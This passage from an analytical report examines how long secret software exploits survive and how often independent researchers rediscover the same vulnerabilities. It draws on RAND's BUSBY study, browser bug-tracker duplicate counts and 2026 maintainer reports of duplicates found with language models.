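Here $\lambda$, called the hazard, is the constant rate at which flaws die. Its best estimate is the number of deaths divided by the flaws' combined time under observation. In the invented stockpile, three deaths in 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 8 = 19 years give a hazard of 0.158 a year. The average lifetime is one divided by the hazard, or 6.3 years. For BUSBY the hazard is 0.145 a year, so the average lifetime is 6.9 years. With 63 deaths, that implies about 435 total years of observation, or 3.4 years per exploit.

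The 95% confidence interval for the average is 5.39 to 8.84 years. In their summary, Ablon and Bogart also mistakenly describe this as the likely life of any given exploit. Single exploits vary far more, and on the fitted curve only about 18% die between those two ages.

Ablon and Bogart chose the exponential curve because the hazard looked roughly constant, but it fits young flaws poorly. A hazard of 0.145 per year would leave about 87% of exploits alive after a year, whereas the observed figure is 79% (confidence interval 71% to 85%). They acknowledge that the curve overestimates survival for the first two years. About 1.6 years of the 6.9-year average come from the part of the curve beyond ten years, where there is almost no data.

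Leaving out these exploits probably made the average too low. BUSBY had little reason to treat a flaw as sensitive once it was public, so most of the 20 to 30 were presumably still secret. If 25 exploits had each stayed secret for 18 months, they would add 37.5 years of observation and no disclosures, raising the average to about 7.5 years.

The 6.9 years (2,521 days) also looks odd because it is well above the 1,501-day average code lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues found, and a flaw can only be secret for part of its code lifetime. The two studies cover different software, and censoring explains some of the remaining gap. Alexopoulos and colleagues could only measure flaws that somebody had already fixed, while Ablon and Bogart also accounted for those not yet fixed.

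The 40% share of flaws that had become public is compatible with the estimate that only a quarter last beyond 9.5 years, even though the collection goes back 14 years. The 40% is a count on one day in 2016, and it mixes flaws from 2003 with flaws from 2014 that had had only two years to die. The 207 flaws also include 58 that were immortal, refactored or uncertain and could never count as deaths. Among the 127 exploits in the survival analysis, half had died after an average of only 3.4 years under observation, which is consistent with three quarters dying by 9.5 years.

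### The collision rate

The survival curve follows each flaw from its own birth. To measure collisions, Ablon and Bogart instead looked at the whole stockpile at regular intervals, as an agency might when it checks which of its exploits are still secret. In her talk, Ablon says they chose an interval, such as 365 days, and let the stockpile grow as researchers found new flaws. At the end of the interval, they counted the flaws that had died and removed them, then added new finds and repeated the process. The collision rate is the median percentage of the stockpile that died per interval.

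For example, suppose a group finds ten flaws in its first year and one dies, leaving nine. It finds 11 more in the second year, and none of the 20 die. It finds five more in the third year, and two of the 25 die. The yearly percentages are 10%, 0% and 8%, so the collision rate is the median, 8%. If the group had checked only once, at the end of the three years, it would have counted three deaths among 26 flaws, or 11.5%.

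For BUSBY, the method gives an overlap of 5.76% with 365-day intervals, 0.87% with 90-day intervals and 40% when all 14 years form a single interval. Ablon and Bogart point out that people who argue about the size of the overlap rarely state the interval, and that without it almost anyone can find a number to support their view.

These rates are medians, so they can't be converted into one another. Four 90-day periods at 0.87% would add up to about 3.4% a year, less than the 5.76% that comes from checking once a year. The median for 30-day intervals is zero because in more than half of them no flaw died, although flaws did die in others. A median doesn't reflect how high the rate was in the worst periods, and it leaves out more as the intervals get shorter.

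The standard deviation, which measures how much the percentage varied from one interval to the next, is 6.79 points for 365 days and 5.3 points for 90 days. Both are larger than the corresponding medians. Since a percentage can't fall below zero, some periods must have had much higher percentages than the typical one. Part of this variation comes from small samples. BUSBY found one of the flaws in 2002 and seven in 2003, so a single death in 2003 would move that year's figure by more than ten points. With only 14 or so yearly intervals, the yearly median of 5.76% could easily be a couple of points too high or too low, so its second decimal place isn't meaningful.

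The rate also includes some deaths that weren't collisions, since the breakdown by category counts flaws that BUSBY published itself among the deaths in each interval. Counting only deaths from security patches, the median is 4.52% for 365 days.

### Why the two headline figures don't match

If every flaw had a 5.76% chance of dying each year, the average flaw would last about 17 years. An average of 6.9 years corresponds to about 13.5% a year. Most of the difference comes from which flaws each method includes in the denominator. The survival analysis leaves out immortal, refactored and uncertain flaws. The interval method keeps them in the stockpile, where they make up over 40% of the total in a typical year and can never count as collisions.

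The interval method also doesn't show how the risk changes with a flaw's age. Of the 127 exploits in the survival analysis, 26 died in their first year. After adjusting for censoring, the risk was about 21% in that year and about 11% in each of the next two. One plausible reason is that the flaws that are easiest to find are found first, leaving the harder ones.

The 21% is probably too high for a newly found flaw, because Ablon and Bogart left out about 65 exploits for reasons nobody can know on the day of discovery, such as a vendor later rewriting the code or abandoning the product. Adding those exploits back, and assuming that outsiders found none of them in their first year, gives 26 deaths among 192 exploits, or about 14%. Both first-year rates are more than double the headline collision rate.

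The study's intervals are slices of the calendar, and each one contains flaws of every age, so its figures are not the risks for a flaw's first year or first 90 days. Some readers of the study have missed this. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article on the US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, gives 5.7% as the risk that someone else discovers a flaw within one year and says the risk for the first 90 days is below 1%. Clary relies on these low figures to argue that the government may be disclosing about as many flaws as it should.

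The collision rate estimates the share of its stockpile that a group like BUSBY should expect to lose to publication in a typical year. The survival data are more useful to someone who has just found a flaw in a current product and wants to know its chances of staying secret.

### Building exploits, buying flaws and predicting their lives

For the 159 exploits with suitable dates, BUSBY took a median of 22 days to go from finding the flaw to having a working exploit. It finished 71% within 31 days and almost a third within a week. About 10% took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955. Some of that was waiting time, because developers often put a difficult flaw aside for months. The time it took to build an exploit was unrelated to how long the exploit lasted.

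Ablon and Bogart also looked for traits that would help a holder predict which flaws would last. They compared types of flaw, platforms, open and closed source code, and classes of exploit, such as those that work remotely and those that need prior access to the machine. None of the differences was statistically significant. Flaws in open-source code had an expected life of 6.5 years, close to the 6.9 years for closed-source code. Linux flaws had an expected life of 8.6 years and Windows flaws 6.4, but the intervals overlap widely (5.3 to 14.1 years and 4.3 to 9.4). Splitting 63 deaths among eight platforms leaves too few in each group to detect anything but a very large difference. Ablon and Bogart say the null result may reflect a lack of data.

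One former manager of exploit developers told RAND that no such trait would ever be found. The manager thought the best sign of a long life was that a flaw belonged to a type other researchers had already searched for thoroughly. Other researchers agreed, but nobody has tested the idea on BUSBY's data.

Flaws that BUSBY bought from outsiders seemed to die sooner. Nine exploits used these purchased flaws. Vendors removed two of the flaws by rewriting code, and the other seven died after an average of 521 days (1.4 years). Ablon and Bogart suggest that this may be an argument for finding flaws in-house. A seller can offer the same flaw to several buyers, which would give it more chances to leak.

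The evidence is thin, though. BUSBY had no discovery dates for the seven, so the 1.4 years apparently runs only from when it finished each exploit. BUSBY bought five of them in 2014 or later, and the data lacks the sensitive exploits from that period. Some flaws bought in those years may have been left out because they had survived.

### Public finders as a stand-in for adversaries

Ablon and Bogart warn that their results apply only to similar stockpiles, and that all their data came from one source. An exploit may use several flaws in a chain, and they counted it as dead when outsiders found any one of them, though replacing that flaw may be easy or difficult. Some "living" flaws may already be known to others, because a vendor may fix a flaw without announcing it, and a researcher who finds one may save it for a hacking contest or keep quiet out of loyalty to a former employer.

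This last problem affects the study's main purpose, which was to help governments judge how far their secret flaws overlap with those of their adversaries. Ablon and Bogart had no data on what adversaries hold, so they measured the overlap between BUSBY and the public (vendors, bounty hunters and anyone else who publishes flaws) and used it as a baseline for the overlap with adversaries. They call this "a weak assumption" because public and private searchers differ in their skills, motives and targets.

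Two private groups could overlap more than BUSBY and the public did, because attackers may want the same kinds of flaw and use similar techniques to find them. They could also overlap less, because private groups tend to stop searching a product once they have a few working exploits for it, while the public includes at least ten times as many people. Clary thinks the measured overlap with the public may overstate the risk, since American agencies and their foreign rivals have different needs and may search in different places. The small overlap with the public is weak evidence of a small overlap between private groups, though Ablon and Bogart suggest at one point that it may indicate one. If BUSBY and bounty hunters rarely find the same flaws because they search differently, BUSBY could still often find the same flaws as another group that searches the way it does.

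The 6.9-year figure has the same limitation. It measures how long a flaw stays out of public view, even if another private group also has it for most of that time. So it probably overstates how long a holder is the only one who knows about the flaw, and there is no way to tell from BUSBY's records by how much.

Clary also notes that the study doesn't cover theft, such as when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released stolen hacking tools. None of the developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that a leak or a customer's use of an exploit had ever exposed one of their flaws. But they said they don't know what customers do with exploits after the sale.

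## Counting duplicate reports in browsers, Android and bounty programmes

Ablon and Bogart relied on the records of one secretive group, BUSBY, which outsiders can't check. Software vendors keep more open records of the flaws people report to them every day. When two people report the same flaw, the vendor marks the later report as a duplicate, and researchers can count the duplicates.

The usual measure is the rediscovery rate, the share of a set of vulnerabilities that two or more independent parties reported:

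$$\text{rediscovery rate} = \frac{\text{vulnerabilities with two or more independent reporters}}{\text{all vulnerabilities in the set}}$$

If a vendor learns of ten different vulnerabilities and two people reported one of them, the rediscovery rate is 10%. If 20 people reported that one, the rate is still 10%. Some authors instead give the number of duplicate reports per original report, which in this example would rise from 10% to 190%.

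### What distorts the count

The largest distortion comes from patching. As with Heartbleed, second reports stop once a patch is out, so they can be counted only between the first report and the patch. If outsiders refind 10% of a vendor's flaws each year at a steady pace, a vendor that takes a year to patch would record a rate of 10%, and one that patches in five weeks would record about 1%, although the flaws are equally easy to find. Someone affiliated with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects may patch within seven days. A low rate can therefore mean that flaws are hard to find or that the vendor patches quickly.

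Missing records also lower the measured rate. People at companies including Cisco and Apple told Herr and colleagues that their own teams' fixes might go unrecorded, and many vendors don't log an outsider's report as a duplicate of something their staff had already found. Two outsiders reported Chrome's bug 119281, one on 21 March 2012 and the other on 28 March. On 4 April, a member of the Chrome security team commented that Google had found it too. If the second outsider hadn't reported it, Herr and colleagues would have counted only one finder, despite Google's find.

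Other errors raise the measured duplicate rate. A reader of a vendor's credits may mistake two people who worked together for separate finders. In OpenSSL's credits, Herr and colleagues treated "and" between two names as a sign of collaboration and "&" as a sign of independent discovery, so that choice could decide whether a flaw counted as a duplicate. Some bounty hunters submit the same flaw under several aliases. A vendor may also merge reports of two similar flaws into one record.

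Bug hunters also follow one another's work, and two people who find the same flaw after the same hint aren't fully independent. In 2017, for example, the researchers Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich found flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner, so anyone following them would have known to look there next.

Herr and colleagues expect their figures to be too low on balance. The figures probably do understate how often anyone else has found a flaw, because they miss people who find one without reporting it. It is less clear that they understate how often two people find the same flaw independently.

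### Early estimates

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment tested Rescorla's assumption that rediscovery is too rare to matter, using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. When a bulletin thanked more than one finder, he read the finders' own announcements or emailed them. He counted the flaw as rediscovered only if at least one finder said the discoveries were independent.

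The bulletins listed 288 vulnerabilities. Microsoft credited nobody for 106 of them, one finder for 168, two independent finders for 12 and three for two. Ozment divided the 14 with more than one finder by the 182 with any credited finder, which gives 7.69%. Dividing by all 288 would give 4.9%, but leaving out the uncredited vulnerabilities makes sense, since Microsoft could hardly record a second finder when it didn't name a first. Herr and colleagues give Ozment's figure as just under 8% in one place and 6.84% in another. Ozment's estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 14 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from under 5% to over 12%.

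Ozment could date both reports for only five of the 14 flaws. The second report came about six days, nine days, 45 days, 15 months and two years after the first. The two slowest cases are in the data only because Microsoft took 18 months to patch one and 25 months to patch the other. Its patches usually took less than three months and rarely more than seven, so a second report that late would normally have come after the patch and not been counted.

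Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) compared the cost of paying bounties with the cost of hiring security staff, and discussed rediscovery only briefly. According to Herr and colleagues, they calculated a mean rediscovery rate of 4.6% for Chrome and had anecdotal evidence of a similar rate for Firefox. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the same two browsers, describes the 2013 study's dataset as very small.

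At a security conference in 2015, Katie Moussouris and Michael Siegel presented rates of duplicate discovery from work by the bounty company HackerOne with researchers at Harvard and MIT. Herr and colleagues report the rates as 9% for immature software and under 1% for "hardened" software. Both came from a simulation of people finding flaws at random, and by 2017 nobody had published a formal paper explaining its method and data. If all flaws were equally easy to find, searchers would find the same ones more often in hardened software, because it has fewer flaws. The simulation gave the opposite result, so it was presumably based on the assumption that the remaining flaws in hardened software are harder to find. That assumption may well be right, but both rates depend on the simulation's inputs rather than on observed duplicates.

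### Four open-source projects

Herr and colleagues set out to replace these scraps with a larger count. They spoke to more than a dozen vendors and open-source projects, but companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Cisco did not provide usable records. That left Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, all of them wholly or mostly open source. The researchers included only vulnerabilities that the projects had rated high or critical, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones. The October 2017 revision of their paper gives these results:

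| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The overall rate of 12.7% mostly reflects Chrome, which supplied two thirds of the vulnerabilities. A sample with more Android flaws would have given a higher figure. The rates also varied by year, ranging from 4.4% to 23.3% across Chrome, Firefox and Android between 2010 and 2017.

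Android's high rate comes from 17 months of data, from July 2015 to November 2016. In July 2015, the security firm Zimperium announced Stagefright, a group of flaws that let an attacker take over an Android phone by sending it a media message. Researchers then found more flaws in the same media library, and some of those appear in the data as duplicates. One of them, CVE-2015-6600, was rediscovered twice. The publicity may have drawn many researchers to the same part of Android and raised the rate above its usual level. Outsiders can't fully check the Android data, because a Google employee combined the company's internal tracker with the public one and passed on the result.

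OpenSSL's 3.5% is based on only two cases out of 57, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 12%, a range that includes Chrome's rate. Heartbleed isn't one of the two because OpenSSL credited only Mehta with finding it. Counting it would raise the rate to about 5%.

Most rediscovered flaws had one duplicate, though a few had four or five and one had 11. About 20% of the rediscovered flaws in Chrome had more than one duplicate, as did about 30% of those in Firefox and Android. If all flaws were equally easy to find and stayed open equally long, the expected share would be about 6% at a rediscovery rate of 10.8%, and about 12% at Android's rate of 21.9%. Some flaws therefore probably attract many finders, while most attract one. Herr and colleagues similarly suggest that the flaws people refind are shallow ones. Some of the excess may also come from flaws that vendors took longer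 to patch, or from hunters following the same hint.

### Duplicates filed by a machine

The first version of the paper, from July 2017, gave higher rates. Its abstract reported, based on more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, that people independently discover 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities at least twice within a year, more than double the earlier estimates. Within days the authors announced that they had made two mistakes.

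Herr and Schneier had trusted the "duplicate" labels in the public bug tracker for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Google tests Chrome with ClusterFuzz, an automated collection of fuzzers that rates the severity of the flaws it finds and files them in the tracker. ClusterFuzz sometimes files the same flaw twice, and some people had also reported the same flaw more than once. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier acknowledged that none of these duplicates involved a second finder.

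The authors then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand. They kept only flaws in the stable release, the version most people use, and counted a duplicate only if two different parties had reported it. Bug 95072 had two later reports from other people, but the authors dropped both because one concerned different software and nobody could reproduce the other.

They still count a flaw when both ClusterFuzz and an outsider found it. They reason that Google is a real finder, that fuzzing is one of its methods, and that attackers can run fuzzers too. This is reasonable for someone who is keeping a flaw secret and wants to know whether the vendor will find it. But some of the 195 Chrome cases are flaws found by one person and Google's computers, so the rate for two people outside Google would be lower.

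Chrome's rate changed a good deal during these revisions. Herr and Schneier first gave a corrected estimate of 6% to 9%, depending on the time window, and the October paper gives 10.8%, about three points below the original. They had said that only the Chrome data would change, but the Firefox rate also fell, from 17.1% to 14%, after they removed records that lacked two separate reporters or a high enough severity. The Chrome flaws hadn't changed, so researchers' decisions about what to count can be enough to shift a rate by several points.

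The July abstract also stated that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government "may be the source of up to one-third" of all zero-days detected in use each year. The calculation started with an estimate by Columbia University researchers that the National Security Agency holds 50 to 250 flaws in a given year. This was multiplied by the paper's rediscovery rates, then halved on the assumption that half of the rediscovered flaws would be unusable or found by friendly or neutral parties. The July rates of 15% to 20% give about four to 25 flaws a year, and "one-third" was presumably based on the top of that range.

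Herr and Schneier withdrew the claim because nobody outside the government knows what kinds of flaw an intelligence agency keeps, so a rate from browser bugs may not apply to those flaws. They called the calculation a thought experiment at best and said it was a mistake to present it as anything more in their abstract. The October paper leaves it out, but Herr and colleagues still argue there that the rates should push policymakers to reconsider when the government may keep a flaw secret. They also mention a direct sample of five serious flaws in the tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked from the agency. Somebody had already found one of the five in use, and the vendor had patched it. That would be a rate of 20%, but they advise scepticism because nobody knows what share of the agency's stock the leak represents.

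### When the second report arrives

According to the October paper, 6.9% of Chrome vulnerabilities had a second report within a month of the first, 9.5% within three months and 10.2% within a year. More duplicates arrived in the first week than in any other period on the paper's chart, and only ten of the 195 duplicates took longer than six months. For Android, the shares were 13.9% within one month, 20.2% within three and 21.6% within six.

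Herr and colleagues conclude that more than 60% of rediscoveries happen within a month for both products. This holds for Chrome, where they had exact dates. For Android, Google supplied only the calendar month of each report, so a second report in the following month could have come anywhere from a day to almost two months after the first. The July abstract gives the same 13.9% as the rate within 60 days, which fits the data better. Only 20 of the 77 Android duplicates arrived in the same calendar month as the original. The paper also gives two averages for the Android lag, just under 1.5 months and more than two months, and the lower one fits the monthly counts.

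They take the longer Android lag as a sign that the finds were independent, because finders who report within days of each other may have been in contact. But the lag is a weak guide to independence. Google and Codenomicon reported Heartbleed days apart with no sign that they had been in contact, while researchers who began examining Android's media library because of the Stagefright news might have needed months to find something there.

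Herr and colleagues also describe their rates, 10.8% to 21.9%, as the share of vulnerabilities rediscovered within a year. This is misleading, because few of these flaws were open to a second report for a whole year. If Google fixed a flaw after three weeks and nobody had reported it again by then, it counts as a flaw that nobody rediscovered in a year. A flaw that stayed unpatched for the full year would have a higher chance of rediscovery than these rates suggest.

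For secret flaws, though, the 12.7% may be too high. Every flaw in the sample had at least one finder willing to report it, and reported flaws are probably easier to find than those nobody has reported yet. So the 12.7% and RAND's collision rate of about 5.8% a year could both be right. Herr and colleagues attribute much of the gap to different data and different questions, but they still think RAND's figure is too low, particularly the rate of under 1% for 90 days.

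### Severity and the length of the window

Counting only severe flaws may also affect the rate. Bugcrowd, a company that connects businesses with bounty hunters, gave Herr and colleagues figures from its internal data, sorted into five levels of severity. The rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws, 28.1% for the second level and 25.8% for the third. Herr and colleagues infer that less severe flaws are easier to rediscover and that a sample of all flaws would have given them a higher rate. They don't say how many flaws Bugcrowd's percentages cover or how long each flaw stayed open.

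In a study of Chromium and Firefox, Atefi and colleagues found that bug hunters rediscovered Chromium's critical flaws most often, but rediscovered low-severity flaws more often than those of high or moderate severity. They suggest that low-severity flaws may be shallow. Another possible explanation is that low-severity flaws took about three times as long to patch as high-severity ones, which left more time for a second report. Chromium's developers took an average of 28 days to patch a critical flaw, 38 for a high-severity one, 47 for a moderate one and 114 for a low one.

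The same data make the result for critical flaws more convincing, since hunters refound them most often despite having the least time to do so. Bounty programmes pay most for critical flaws, which probably draws more people to look for them. In Firefox, too, hunters rediscovered critical and high-severity flaws more often than the rest, although developers patched them faster. Bugcrowd's figures show the opposite, and there is no evidence to settle whether the difference comes from the software, the hunters or the patching times.

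Patching times also complicate comparisons between types of flaw. In Chromium, hunters rediscovered permission errors (where a program grants access it shouldn't) more often than other types, and developers took an average of 103 days to patch them. In Firefox, hunters most often rediscovered incorrect type conversions, where a program treats one kind of data as another. Those took only about 25 days to patch, so slow patching can't explain their high rediscovery rate.

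### Chromium and Firefox reports up to 2022

Atefi and colleagues had far more data than Herr and colleagues because they included flaws of every severity and reports on test versions. They collected 25,358 Chromium reports from September 2008 to September 2022 and 6,066 Firefox reports from January 2012 to September 2022. To avoid the errors of July 2017, they kept only the earliest report when one person reported a flaw several times. They also left out cases where Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had reopened an incomplete report under a new number and marked the old one as a duplicate.

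Atefi and colleagues count 3,905 duplicate and 21,453 original reports for Chromium, or 18.2 duplicates per 100 originals. This isn't the rediscovery rate, because one flaw can have several duplicates. The ratio for Firefox is 26.3. They say that most of their measures hold steady over the years, but the yearly counts in their appendix show a clear fall for Firefox, from 40 duplicates per 100 originals in 2017 to 23 in 2019 and ten in 2021. Firefox reports from outsiders fell from 282 to 88 over the same years, and two hunters are less likely to find the same flaw when fewer are looking.

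They report rediscovery rates separately for stable releases and for development releases, which mostly testers and bounty hunters use. The last column of the table below divides each rediscovery rate by the average patching time, as a rough correction for the time available for rediscovery.

| Release | Outside reporters | Average days to patch | Rediscovery rate | Rate per 100 days open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
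| Chromium, stable | 1,297 | 81 | 8.63% | 10.7% |
| Chromium, development | 198 | 12 | 4.26% | 34.5% |
| Firefox, stable | 413 | 74 | 9.27% | 12.6% |
| Firefox, development | 285 | 103 | 12.37% | 12.0% |

In both browsers, the release with the slower patches has the higher rediscovery rate. Chromium's development releases have a low rate of 4.26%, but developers patched their flaws in 12 days on average. For each day that flaws stayed open, hunters rediscovered them about three times as often as in the stable release, even though the stable release had more than six times as many outside reporters. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in development releases are easier to find, and that testing removes many of the easy ones before public release. The Firefox evidence is weaker because its two daily rates are almost the same, so the conclusion there depends on the stable release having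 45% more reporters.

The correction is crude, because a few flaws that stay open for years can raise the average patching time a lot. Atefi and colleagues also measured the effect of time more directly. For each day after the first report, they took the flaws that were still unpatched and calculated what share of them somebody rediscovered on that day. A quick patch then no longer makes a flaw look hard to find, because the flaw drops out of the calculation once developers have fixed it. They fitted this curve to the Chromium data:

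$$P(t) \approx 0.01 \times t^{-0.70}$$

Here $t$ is the number of days since the first report. The chance of a second report is about 1% on the first day, 0.2% on the tenth and 0.04% on the hundredth. The Firefox curve falls slightly more slowly, with an exponent of −0.61. If a Chromium flaw stays unpatched for 90 days, the daily chances add up to about a 10% chance that somebody rediscovers it. The published coefficient has only one significant digit, so the figure could be from 5% to 15%. The estimate covers flaws of all severities in both kinds of release, and it is still many times RAND's 90-day rate.

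The decline could mean that some flaws are easy to spot, so several people find them almost at once, while the rest can stay hidden for a long time. Atefi and colleagues favour this explanation, and it fits BUSBY's records, where a flaw's first year was the most dangerous. They also considered whether early duplicates cluster in stable releases because hunters save up flaws they find in development releases and report them once the code becomes stable. Hunters might do this if it paid more, but the researchers checked the reward rules of both programmes and found no such bonus. They could not test whether people tend to find flaws soon after developers introduce them, which would also put reports close together.

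These records end in September 2022, before hunters commonly used language models to search for flaws, so the rates don't include the duplicates these tools now cause.

### Bounty hunters and attackers

Duplicate counts come from people who report flaws, and attackers may find different ones. Atefi and colleagues used a US government catalogue and comments in the bug trackers to identify 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. All of the exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 78.9% of the flaws that outsiders reported. The exploited flaws were also more severe. In Firefox, 62.5% were critical, compared with 25.8% of outsiders' reports.

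These differences don't show that attackers search differently, because attackers may find plenty of flaws they have little use for, such as those in test versions that few people run or those that do little damage. Exploited and reported flaws look more alike by type. Errors in handling memory buffers were the most common exploited flaws in both browsers. They were also the most common type in outsiders' reports on Firefox and a close second in those on Chromium. Attackers exploited one part of Firefox, called XPConnect, more than any other, while outsiders seldom reported flaws there. With only 18 exploited Firefox flaws, though, a few attacks could account for that difference.

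The exploited flaws make up less than 0.4% of the different flaws in either browser's records. This is a minimum for the share attackers knew about, because it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. It also isn't a rediscovery rate, because some of the 55 exploited flaws probably got into the trackers only because someone caught the attack, and no bounty hunter had found those.

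## Why independent searchers find the same flaw

Independent searchers can find many of the same flaws without any leak. A flaw may be easy to find, or the searchers may have run the same tool or read the same news and then looked in the same file.

### How unequal odds create overlap

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and every searcher has a 10% chance of finding each one. Two searchers will find about ten flaws apiece and have one in common. Now suppose that ten of the flaws are easy, with a 55% chance each, and the other 90 are hard, with a 5% chance. Each searcher still finds about ten, but now they have about three in common. The general formula is:

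$$\text{expected overlap} = \frac{\sum_j p_j^2}{\sum_j p_j} = \bar p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p}$$

Here $p_j$ is the chance that one searcher finds flaw $j$, $\bar p$ is the average chance, and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, the variance, measures how much the chances differ between flaws. The overlap is the share of the flaws one searcher finds that the other also finds. With equal chances, the variance is zero and the overlap is 10%. In the example with easy and hard flaws, the variance is 0.0225, so the overlap is 0.1 + 0.225, or 32.5%.

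Some of this inequality comes from the flaws themselves. A missing check where a program reads data from outside is easier to notice than an error that needs several rare events in the right order. That would help explain why Herr and colleagues found a few flaws with four or more duplicates, while most had none.

Tools add to the inequality, because each one finds some flaws easily and misses others. Suppose half of the 100 flaws show up only under fuzzer A and half only under fuzzer B, and each run finds a random fifth of the flaws its fuzzer can detect. Two people with the same fuzzer share 20% of their finds on average, and two people with different fuzzers share none. If searchers start out evenly split and then all switch to A, the average overlap rises from 10% to 20%, but the flaws that only B can detect become safer to keep secret. Similar tools probably explain some of Chrome's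 duplicates, where Google's ClusterFuzz and an outsider found the same flaw.

News about a vulnerability makes independent searchers more likely to find the same flaws for a while, as the Stagefright announcement probably did for Android's media library. When searchers focus on the same area, they also find the same flaws at about the same time, as seems to have happened with a pair of flaws in computer chips.

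### Meltdown and Spectre

Processors save time by running some instructions before checking whether a program is allowed to run them. If it isn't, the processor throws the results away, but traces stay behind in the chip. An article in Communications of the ACM explains that a program can detect these traces by timing how long it takes to read data, because data already in the cache, a small fast memory, comes back sooner. Meltdown and Spectre, which became public in January 2018, use this method to read memory that should be off limits.

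Researchers at Google, other technology firms and universities found the flaws independently in 2017, according to Fortune (2018). Jann Horn, a 22-year-old on Google's Project Zero team, found them that April, according to the Taipei Times (2018). He told Intel and other chip companies on 1 June, the Daily Herald reported. Anders Fogh, a researcher at the security firm G DATA, was working on the same idea in his evenings. On 28 July he published a negative result, saying he had failed to read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Horn had reported the flaws before Fogh's post appeared.

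Fogh (2018), in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, compares research on processors to drawing a map. Researchers start from the same published results, so they see the same frontier. Work on stealing secrets through the cache began in earnest around 2005. In 2013, three researchers noticed that when an ordinary program tries to read kernel memory, the processor does much of the work before blocking the read, which reveals the memory's layout but not its contents. Several papers in 2016 showed that the processor did more of this work than it needed to, and another showed that its predictions of which instructions come next also leaked information. Fogh writes that by the end of 2016, Meltdown was "a single blind spot on the map", surrounded by known results.

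Fogh's own history fits this account. Before he and Daniel Gruss, a researcher in Graz, Austria, began to collaborate, they had twice done the same work at the same time, once on a leak in memory chips and once on a processor instruction.

The Graz team also found Meltdown, but it had more help than Horn. Fogh had pitched his idea in March 2017 to Gruss and his colleague Michael Schwarz, who were sceptical and too busy to take it up. Later they noticed developers pushing hard to get changes into Linux without giving the usual reasons. Schwarz told reporters that this looked suspicious, and the team concluded that the big technology companies were secretly repairing something serious. The Graz find is therefore good evidence that a quiet repair can reveal a flaw, but weaker evidence of independent discovery.

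Fogh admits that he is speculating, and he traces the path backwards from a flaw already known to exist. Other blind spots may have held no flaw or never been examined, so it is hard to tell from this collision how often independent searchers reach the same flaw this way. But all the papers he lists were public, so a private group could have followed them to the same flaw, although none of these accounts contains evidence that one did.

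The publication of Meltdown and Spectre then drew many more people into the search. In *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (November 2018), Schneier noted that several variants had appeared that year and that researchers had just announced seven more attacks on processors. He expected still more, because the first two had shown researchers where to look. These were new flaws, not rediscoveries, but if someone had been keeping a similar flaw secret since 2016, far more people were looking for it by the end of 2018.

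### What maintainers saw in 2026

Language models could produce a larger overlap than any fuzzer, since anyone can ask one in plain English to search a program for flaws, and many people ask the same few models similar questions. In April 2026, maintainers began a long thread called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. Jeremy Stanley, one of the maintainers, wrote that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivial for others to find, and to stop keeping such reports under embargo. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, reasoning that a model would give similar answers to people who asked similar questions.

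On 29 April, Clemens Lang, who works on encryption software at Red Hat, wrote that several independent groups using language models were sending his team duplicate reports before the embargo ended. The next day Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, wrote that the kernel was also getting duplicates from different groups in the time it takes to merge a fix, "just within a few days". Douglas Bagnall gave the only number on 21 May, when he wrote that people had reported "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, which lets other systems share files with Windows computers, more than once.

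Alan Coopersmith of Oracle linked to similar complaints from the kernel project and from the makers of three DNS servers (BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS), which translate website names into addresses.

ROI AI, which posted from a company sales address, disagreed, saying it had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had sent a dozen or so reports to one major project, and nobody had called any of them invalid or duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that many projects now discard AI-generated reports without answering, so silence meant little, and that he trusted the people who handle the reports. If Bagnall's figure of one third applied to that project, and each repeated flaw was reported twice, about a quarter of all reports would be duplicates, and the chance of finding none in 12 reports would be about 3%. ROI AI's experience would therefore be some evidence against frequent duplicates if the project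 had answered, but there is no sign that it did.

The maintainers see the reports first-hand and their observations are consistent, but they used no common method. Lang and Kroah-Hartman gave no counts, and Kroah-Hartman did not say how many of the kernel's duplicates came from language models. Bagnall did not say how many bugs his one-third figure covers, how long they stayed open or how the finders had searched. His figure is well above the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found for four projects, but they counted mostly severe flaws. Android also reached 21.9% long before anyone used language models this way.

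More reports also mean more duplicates, even if the duplicate rate stays the same. According to the curve that Atefi and colleagues fitted to Chromium's records up to 2022, about 3% of flaws get a second report within five days. At that rate, a project that receives 200 valid reports a month would see five or six such duplicates. Maintainers used to a handful of reports would notice the increase, whether or not the new finders shared a tool.

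PentesterLab (2026), a security training site, describes a bug bounty bot that Joseph Thacker and a partner spent five months building, which reportedly found 126 vulnerabilities. Vendors accepted or were still considering 77, closed 14 as informative or not applicable, and marked 35 as duplicates. Leaving out the 14, 31% were duplicates. That figure doesn't count flaws that the bot reported first and someone else reported later, so the full overlap is probably higher. Bugcrowd's older duplicate rates for its three most severe levels ranged from 17% to 28%, so 31% is not a dramatic change.

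### Dirty Frag

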